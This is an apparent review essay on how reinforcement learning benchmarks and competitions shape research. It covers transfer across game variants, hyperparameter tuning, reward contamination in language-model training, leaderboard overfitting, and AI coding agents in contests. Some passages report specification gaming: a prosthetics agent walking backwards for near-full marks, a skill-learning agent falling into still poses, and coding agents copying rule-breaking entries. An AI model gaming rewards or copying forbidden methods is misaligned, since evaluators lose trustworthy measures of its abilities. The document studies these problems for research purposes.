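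Many Atari games came with variants for experienced players, which can be used to test agents on material they haven't trained on. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) used all 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. They trained agents on the basic version of each game and ran them on the variants without further training. These agents usually scored below agents trained on the variant itself, though they did better in some Breakout variants. The amount of transfer depended on the combination of changes, such as faster bombs with moving shields, and adding up the separate effects of each change did not explain it.

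Further training on the variant for 10 million steps, a twentieth of the original training, helped in most cases and generally gave better results than the same amount of training from scratch. Rusu and colleagues also found that the basic game was often not the best starting point, particularly for variants with many changes. An organiser who wants to know whether skills carry over should therefore try more than one training game, because a failure may reflect a poor choice of game.

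### Settings tuned in one environment and used in others

The experiments on levels and variants mostly test what a trained agent has learned. They do not show whether the learning method's settings suit only one game. In the first Atari benchmark, researchers chose settings on a few training games and then tested on the rest. Machado and colleagues recommended this practice but found that later researchers often ignored it and sometimes tuned settings for each game separately.

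Patterson and colleagues measured the effect of such tuning in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*. They tested four learning algorithms in six small environments, including Mountain Car and a simulated moon landing, with 48 or 72 combinations of settings per algorithm. They ran every combination 250 times in each environment, so they knew the true ranking of the algorithms with high confidence.

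Their benchmark allows each algorithm only one combination of settings for all six environments. An evaluator first runs every combination a few times, then puts the results on a common scale by replacing each score with the share of all scores in that environment that it beats. The evaluator then runs the combination with the highest average many more times to get an accurate result.

All the algorithms scored lower under this rule, in some runs by almost 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. One of them, a neural-network method called DeepQ, looked reliable when the researchers tuned it for each environment. With a single combination of settings for all six, it did worse than random play in two of them, because the settings that gave the best average lowered its scores in those two. Tuning for each environment had hidden how badly DeepQ could fail, but in this example it had not changed the order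 of the four algorithms.

False winners did appear when the researchers imitated the small number of runs in typical papers. They simulated 10,000 papers by sampling from their data, with the algorithms tuned for a single environment in each. With three runs per combination, the ranking was wrong in 54% of the simulated papers on Cliff World and 47% of those on Acrobot. With 30 runs, it was still wrong in 14% and 22%. Under the new benchmark, three runs per combination for tuning gave the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 cases, because each average covered six environments.

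That benchmark still tests settings in the same environments that the evaluator used to choose them. Patterson and colleagues therefore also tuned on two randomly chosen environments and tested on all six, including the four they had not used for tuning. They used 100 runs per combination to keep noise low, but the ranking of the algorithms still varied greatly with the choice of the two environments. In the moon-landing task, settings chosen in other environments were often likely to do worse than random play. For these algorithms at least, settings tuned on a few environments were not safe to use in others.

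### Two versions of one hopping robot

Patterson and colleagues varied the settings, while *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared four published algorithms on two environments that researchers tend to treat as the same task. In both, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper has to hop forwards, and both run on the same physics software. One environment belongs to OpenAI Gym and the other to the DeepMind Control Suite, another widely used collection. The designers of all four algorithms had originally presented results on the Gym version.

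The researchers trained new agents in each version, with 30 seeds, so they were testing whether the algorithms, rather than trained policies, carried over between simulators. SAC, a popular algorithm that learns without a model of the environment, solved the Gym version but struggled with the DeepMind version. MBPO and ALM, which do learn a model, matched or beat SAC in Gym but earned no reward in the DeepMind version. A researcher's advice on whether to learn a model would therefore depend on which Hopper they had used.

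The DeepMind Hopper has a joint that the Gym Hopper lacks, and its episodes continue after a fall, though the robot earns no reward while it is down. To test whether the rule about falls explained the results, Voelcker and colleagues changed the Gym version so that its episodes also continued. MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM scored about the same as before, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

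The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, receives no reward from the task and tries to learn behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Its designers had reported a variety of hopping movements in Gym, but in the DeepMind version the robot fell into different poses and stayed there. Lying still in twenty different positions satisfies the algorithm's goal, and only the Gym rule that ends an episode after a fall had prevented it. The hopping that had seemed to come from the algorithm was therefore partly due to the environment.

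This experiment shows that success on one version of Hopper was not enough to conclude that an algorithm "can make a one-legged robot hop". It does not show that the designers overfitted their algorithms to Gym, because rewards are rarer in the DeepMind version, which may simply be a harder problem that these particular methods can't handle. Nor is it evidence against learning a model in general, since TD-MPC2, a more recent algorithm of that type, does well on the DeepMind Hopper.

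### Why Kaggle rankings survived a new test

The strongest evidence that overfitting is less common than many people fear comes from supervised learning. On the website Kaggle, entrants submit predictions for a whole test set, but until the deadline they see only their score on its public part. The private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If entrants had adapted to the public part, their private scores should have been clearly lower than their public ones.

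In the 34 competitions that scored entries by accuracy, the average difference between public and private accuracy was usually within two percentage points and was about as often negative as positive. One of these competitions received over 35,000 submissions. Only five competitions had larger gaps, and all five had unusual test data. In one, the public and private parts came from different distributions. Three had a public or private test set of about 90 to 210 examples, and the fifth took its examples from only seven people.

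Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of overfitting among the top 10% of submissions, where the gaps were larger than chance would usually produce, but the effect was typically below one percentage point. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. If a similar minimum applies to reinforcement learning, RoboEval's 400 public episodes and AssetOpsBench's 11 scenarios gave much less protection against overfitting.

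An earlier study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), built new test sets for the image-recognition benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on ImageNet and 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking stayed almost exactly the same. The new images seem to have been slightly harder for every model.

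These results are compatible with the Hopper experiment. A simple formula shows why. Suppose the score of method i in domain d is

a_i + b_d + c_{i,d} + noise,

where a_i is the method's general strength, b_d is how easy the domain is for everybody, and c_{i,d} is how well this method happens to suit this domain. When two methods compete in the same domain, b_d cancels out. New test data from that domain bring new noise and perhaps a different b_d, if the new cases are harder, but a_i and c_{i,d} stay as they were. The order therefore holds as long as the test is large enough to keep the noise small. A new domain replaces c_{i,d} for both methods, and that can reverse the order.

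For example, suppose method A has a general strength of 50, plus a bonus of 15 in the domain its designers tuned it for. Method B has a general strength of 55 and a bonus of 5 in that domain, so A wins there by 65 to 60. On new data from the same domain that are ten points harder for both, A still wins, by 55 to 50. In a domain where neither has a bonus, B wins by 55 to 50. More test cases from the first domain would only confirm that A is better there.

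Tuning to a domain increases c_{i,d}, which also raises the score on a hidden test from the same domain. For a Kaggle sponsor who wants to classify more data of the same kind, that increase is a real improvement. Roelofs and colleagues say they studied only overfitting from repeated use of a test set, and they suspect that changes in the data are the more pressing problem. Their results are a good reason to worry less about leaderboards with large test sets, but they don't show whether a method that wins at Sonic or Minecraft will work elsewhere.

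### Random rewards and leaked maths questions

The same difficulty has since appeared in reinforcement learning for language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes answers to questions, often in mathematics, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. If the model then scores higher on a maths test, it seems to have learned to reason better.

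In 2025 Shao and colleagues found that models such as Qwen2.5-Math became substantially more accurate even when trained with random or wrong rewards, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. The effect was largely specific to the Qwen family, so a researcher who tests a new reward only on Qwen models may credit it with a gain that almost any reward would have produced.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning that the test questions had appeared in the model's training text. Its experiments include three kinds of false reward. The first gives each answer a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. The second gives wrong answers a 1 and correct answers a 0. The third rewards the model for repeating a wrong answer it often gives.

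Training on random rewards should teach a model nothing. For each question, the training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers, then makes those with above-average rewards in the group more likely and the others less likely. If two of four answers get a 1 by chance, GRPO favours those two, but next time it is just as likely to favour the other two. Over many questions, these changes should cancel out. If the score rises anyway, the improvement must come from something the model already had, possibly memorised answers.

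*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation. GRPO uses clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer, so the effects of random rewards may no longer cancel out exactly. According to the paper, clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. That could raise a score without any leaked questions. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and training makes it give its most common answer 90% of the time, its accuracy on that question rises to 90% although it has learned no mathematics.

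This reply argues that its training data were not contaminated, because none of the data sets it used appears among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, since the same question can reach a model through another source. It also covers only the training questions, so a model could still have memorised the test questions.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* defends the memorisation account by identifying particular layers in the network that, in its analysis, switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. To find leaked questions, the researchers selected those that the model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. This selection partly assumes the conclusion, because a model may also start to answer correctly through better reasoning or by luck. If a model samples its answers and has a 50% chance of getting each question right, an average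 of one question in four will change from wrong to right between two tests without any training.

Both explanations could be true, since a model that spreads its choices less widely may also recall memorised answers more often. Newly written questions would help separate them, because a model can't have memorised their answers. Researchers can also train a control model with random rewards, much as Keshari compared trained Procgen agents with random play, and attribute only the improvement beyond the control's to correct rewards.

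## What competitions have changed in research practice

No controlled experiment can show how competitions changed research, because nobody can rerun the past twenty years without them. Organisers have claimed an influence from the start. When announcing the 2006 event, White credited regular contests with helping to drive progress in data mining, planning and robotics. That may be true, but it is an organiser's opinion. Firmer evidence has to come from what the contests left behind, such as software, environments and winning methods.

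### Shared software

To share an environment, researchers must share a working program, not just a data file, and in the 2000s they wrote these programs in incompatible frameworks. Tanner and White (2009) describe *RL-Glue*, the software behind the early competitions, which divides an experiment into four programs: the agent, the environment, an experiment program that starts episodes and measures performance, and RL-Glue itself, which passes messages between the other three.

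The agent and the environment are separate programs that can communicate over a network, so an agent written in Java can act in an environment written in C++. This separation also suits secret testing, because organisers can replace the environment without changing the agent.

The organisers added all their environments and sample agents to a public collection, the RL-Library. Tanner and White also mention university courses and published experiments that used RL-Glue, and a project to connect it to an Atari emulator, but give no totals. Tanner, White and Sutton (2009) trace RL-Glue to a 1996 project, nine years before the first contest. The competitions gave teams a reason to adopt it, since they needed it to enter.

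Later contests often use interfaces in the style of Gym, the Python library that OpenAI released in 2016 and the predecessor of Gymnasium. In this case, research practice mostly influenced the competitions, as organisers adopted a format that researchers already knew.

### Environments, methods and newcomers

Later use of a contest's environment is limited evidence that the contest influenced research. Researchers still use Procgen in 2026, but its designers had published it before the contest, and it might have spread anyway. The Sonic contest drew more teams than the Procgen contest, yet few researchers seem to use its test levels now. The strongest evidence of influence is MineRL's diamond task, which several groups adopted outside the competition.

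No one seems to have counted how many papers use environments that competitions introduced. The closest figure is from *Position*, in which Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) examined 144 reinforcement learning papers with experiments from NeurIPS 2022. They found that 131 compared algorithms on benchmarks, but they did not separate benchmarks that began as competitions from the rest.

Winning teams have mostly adapted existing methods, such as PPO, DDPG and phasic policy gradient. Some of their ideas spread to later contests in the same series. The 2019 walking champions, for example, reused the running-first curriculum of 2018. No reinforcement learning contest has changed a whole field, but a contest in biology has. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the 2024 Nobel Prize that John Jumper shared as the first for benchmark-driven research. Jumper's team built AlphaFold, which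 predicts the shapes of proteins and demonstrated its accuracy in CASP, a contest on proteins whose measured shapes are not yet public. Biologists needed those predictions, so a method that did well in the contest was also useful for their research.

Competitions have attracted many people, growing from eight teams in 2006 to hundreds a decade later. Registration figures overstate participation, though, since most teams that registered for the Sonic contest never submitted anything. It is also unclear how many newcomers stayed in the field.

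### The case for a common test

Whiteson and Littman (2011), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that expert judgement cannot validate ideas that go against the experts' intuition. In the Flatland contest, for example, the organisers expected very large problems to slow the planning programs down, but those programs won easily. Without the contest, the organisers might have kept that expectation much longer.

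Fields without a common test have their own problems. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers working on recommender systems use different metrics and split the same data in different ways. In one case, two metrics ranked the same methods in opposite orders. Researchers then tend to find a set-up that suits their method, perhaps without realising it. The paper also describes how research on search engines stagnated for about a decade because researchers compared new methods with weak old ones. In a competition, each team is compared with the other teams' best entries, on a metric that somebody else chose.

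A contest should remove the freedom to change how results are evaluated, but it does so only if the organisers keep to their own rules. Procgen's organisers changed both the weights and the treatment of repeated trials after announcing them.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) defends benchmarks, and Hardt summarises the defence in an essay of the same title. The essay accepts the usual complaints, including that benchmarks narrow research and reward gaming. By the rules of statistics, researchers should have locked their test sets away, but they put them on the internet and competed over them for years. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and asks why they worked at all.

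Rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as they do on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a data set the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era network designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

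All of these tests involve classifying images. There is less reason to trust rankings in reinforcement learning, where switching between two versions of one hopping robot reversed the order of published algorithms. Hardt also expects rankings of language models to be less stable, because a model may have seen similar questions in training. The proposed remedy is to train every model on the same practice material just before the test.

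A further weakness of benchmarks that combine many tasks is that the order of two entries can depend on which other entries take part. Hardt explains this by comparing such benchmarks to elections. Suppose a contest ranks entries by their average place in three games. Entry A places 1st, 1st and 2nd, and entry B places 2nd, 2nd and 1st, so A leads. Now add two weak entries that take the last two places in the first two games but finish between B and A in the third. A's places become 1st, 1st and 4th, while B's stay the same, so B wins.

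### Which entry wins, and why

Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, made the classic case against competitive testing. He compared most studies of search algorithms in operations research to track meets. A race shows which program is faster but not why, because each program uses every clever device available and the programs differ in too many ways. Hooker argues that engineers could not learn much about structures if their only experiments were contests between complete bridges. MSRL's second place in Procgen left a similar question open, since nobody could separate the effect of its regularisation from that of its tuning.

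Hooker proposes controlled experiments as an alternative and illustrates them with a logic problem. Given a list of formulas, a program must decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every formula is satisfied. The program sets one variable to true, explores what follows, then tries false. Success depends heavily on the branching rule, which selects the next variable. One explanation for why some rules work well was that they lead to branches that probably contain a solution. Another was that they simplify the remaining problem as much as possible.

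Researchers modeled each explanation mathematically, derived predictions and tested the rules in deliberately simple programs. The results refuted the first explanation and agreed with the second. The programs were slower than the best ones in the literature, so the study contributed nothing if judged only by speed.

Hooker also describes how a set of test problems can bias a field even when everybody is honest. Problems become standard because some published algorithm solved them. New algorithms with different strengths then do badly on those problems, and their inventors give up or fail to publish. This resembles environment overfitting, except that the tailoring comes from selection across many researchers, so a careful designer can't prevent it.

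Hooker considers competitive testing suitable for development, as opposed to research, and praises the DIMACS challenges, a series of algorithm contests, for encouraging better experiments. A railway that wants a good scheduling program, for example, can use the winner of Flatland without fully understanding why it won. Entrants can also run controlled experiments, as reason8.ai did in 2017 when it trained its running agent with and without mirrored data.

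In *Warning*, Drummond and Japkowicz call the standard comparison of algorithms an addiction. They complain that readers trust a result because the paper uses the accepted data, measure and statistical test, without asking what these establish. They disagree about the remedy, so much of the paper is a debate. One side wants a radical overhaul and warns that researchers stop studying what they can't measure. Early machine learning researchers, for example, cared a great deal about whether people could understand a program's decisions, and interest declined partly because nobody had a measure for this. Natural walking was similarly hard to measure in the 2018 prosthetics contest, where an agent that walked backwards could score nearly full marks.

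Defenders of benchmarks reply that without rigorous tests, researchers would waste years on attractive ideas that don't work. They also doubt that an algorithm that does well on 30 varied data sets can be overfitted to all of them. This is a fair defence of broad benchmarks, but it does little to support a contest with only one game.

### How the choice of tasks affects the winner

Dehghani and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on which tasks are included. They used the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark with eight tasks, to recalculate the ranking for every possible selection of tasks. Across the 70 ways of choosing four tasks, six different models ranked first.

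They did the same kind of analysis for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data without acting. They compared the ranking of seven methods on each task with their ranking on the combined score. The average rank correlation, measured by Kendall's τ, was about 0.49 for 46 Atari games and 0.54 for nine control tasks. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Seven methods make 21 pairs, so a single task reverses about five of them on average. In a contest built around one game, the organiser's choice of game may therefore have a considerable effect on which method wins.

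Once a benchmark is a few years old, the leading entries rely on tricks that suit it, and a new kind of method that can't use them starts at a disadvantage. Reviewers add to this disadvantage by asking for results on familiar benchmarks. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that reviewers treat benchmark scores as a basic check on a new idea and stop requiring it to beat the record.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how research concentrates on particular data sets. They sorted 43,140 papers from 2015 to 2020 into 137 communities, each working on one task. Research within these communities increasingly relied on fewer data sets. Data sets created by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded use.

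In a later summary, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* (2023), Koch cautions that overfitting and social harm are possible consequences of this concentration, not findings of the study. Some concentration is also necessary, because results on different data sets are hard to compare. The study did not examine whether competitions increase concentration. A popular contest could increase it by drawing many teams to one task, but a new contest could reduce it, since new contests often introduce tasks that nobody has used before.

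### The cost of a reliable ranking

White, who announced the 2006 competition, also co-wrote the 2024 survey of NeurIPS papers. In it, Jordan and colleagues argue that reliable rankings in reinforcement learning often take too much computation to produce. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small, classic environments to closely approximate the true results, then drew smaller samples from these runs to imitate ordinary studies.

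One paper concludes that researchers should not rely on a common method of calculating confidence intervals when they use fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds unless one algorithm was clearly ahead in every environment. Many highly cited papers use between one and five seeds.

For a contest like Procgen, training each of the ten finalists' entries 100 times instead of three would take up to 40,000 GPU-hours per track. Compute is less of an obstacle when organisers test finished agents, as in RoboEval, because a new seed then requires only another episode, not another training run. Organisers also don't need 100 trials to see that an entry with three times the baseline's score is better.

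Jordan and colleagues recommend more of what Hooker called scientific testing, which they found in 51 of the 144 papers. Their own example concerns exploration, meaning how an agent finds out about places it rarely visits. They used a small maze of four rooms with two goals, one ten steps from the start and worth 5 points, the other 17 steps away and worth 10. One method gives the agent a bonus of

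β / √n,

where n is the number of times it has taken the same action in the same place and β sets the size of the bonus. Another method starts more of the episodes in places that the agent has seldom visited.

They wanted to know whether these methods improve the agent's policy everywhere or only along its usual route. They therefore measured

√( Σ_s (v(s) − v*(s))² ),

where v(s) is the reward the agent can expect from place s, and v*(s) is the most that a policy with the same amount of random exploration could expect. Starting in seldom-visited places improved the policy over a larger part of the maze, about as well as starting in places chosen at random. Surprisingly, no method came close to the best possible values. A leaderboard that reports only the reward from the normal starting point would not reveal where the policy is still poor.

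The experiment suggests when to use the second method, which a ranking could not show. But it involves one small maze, and the method requires a simulator that can put the agent anywhere. Jordan and colleagues would still use benchmarks afterwards to check whether an idea works outside such controlled conditions.

### Who can compete

Computing power limits who can take part. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) reports that researchers without much of it struggle even to reproduce earlier results, and offers a shared collection of recorded experiments they can use instead. In the 2018 prosthetics contest, one leading team used over a thousand times as much computing as another. Limits on the final training run, like those in MineRL, only partly narrow such gaps.

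*Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning contest that the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supported in January 2024. An agent had to find an object in a simulated copy of an MIT building, using a camera, a depth sensor and its own position. The organisers provided a Gym-compatible interface and a PPO baseline, lent workstations with graphics processors and held office hours, but only three teams took part, all of them MIT students. The winner found the object in 86 of 100 episodes and the runner-up in 85, a difference far too small to show which agent was better. The contest may have been good training for the students, but it seems unlikely to have influenced the field.

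The same programme's 2024 contest on satellites was larger, though it used supervised learning. Of 126 registered teams, 35 submitted programs that identified changes in a satellite's behaviour from its recorded orbit. The winning team scored 0.95 on the public test and 0.81 on the private one. Overfitting to the leaderboard may explain the drop, but so may the different mix of real and simulated orbits in the two tests. Prothmann and colleagues' figures imply that only 30 of the 1,900 public orbits came from real satellites, compared with 372 of the 502 private ones. The private test was therefore much closer to what the Air Force needs, and it exposed a weakness that more simulated test cases would have missed.

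The organisers also tried to reward explanation by basing 20% of the top ten teams' final scores on a written report about their method and 80% on performance. The winner's published total was 0.960. A private score of 0.81 with a perfect report would give only 0.848, while a public score of 0.95 with a perfect report would give exactly 0.96. The organisers may therefore have used the easier public test for the final ranking, unless they rescaled the scores.

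### When AI agents write the entries

AI coding agents have made contests easier to enter but harder to run. The best account so far is OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, a 2026 report on an eight-week contest in training small language models. The task was not reinforcement learning, but any contest that accepts code would face the same problems. Each model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and the model had to train within ten minutes on eight graphics processors. More than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries, and the vast majority mentioned using coding agents.

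According to OpenAI, the agents helped people set up experiments, understand unfamiliar code and try speculative ideas that might otherwise have taken too long. A sponsor also provided $1 million worth of computing. Besides the main leaderboard, OpenAI ran a track for technically interesting approaches, where the score mattered less. Half of the entries on that track's leaderboard still beat the basic baseline.

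Many entries were slightly modified versions of the current leading entries. Participants submitted their code publicly, so good and bad ideas both spread quickly. When an entry broke the rules and scored unusually well, other people's agents sometimes copied the forbidden idea and developed it further. Private submissions would prevent some of this copying, but entrants would also learn less from one another.

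The copying made it harder to decide who deserved credit. OpenAI praises one entry for combining improvements from two earlier entries and "likely" a third, so the organisers were not certain where all its ideas came from. People also couldn't inspect every entry, because hundreds arrived on some days. OpenAI built a program based on its coding agent, Codex, to flag entries for human review, and participants made tools that helped others check their work against the rules.

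OpenAI reran every entry on the main leaderboard, which was practical because each training run took ten minutes. Retraining 2,000 entries under MineRL's four-day limit could take almost 22 years of processor time. Organisers would first have to screen most of them using a method that needs less computation.
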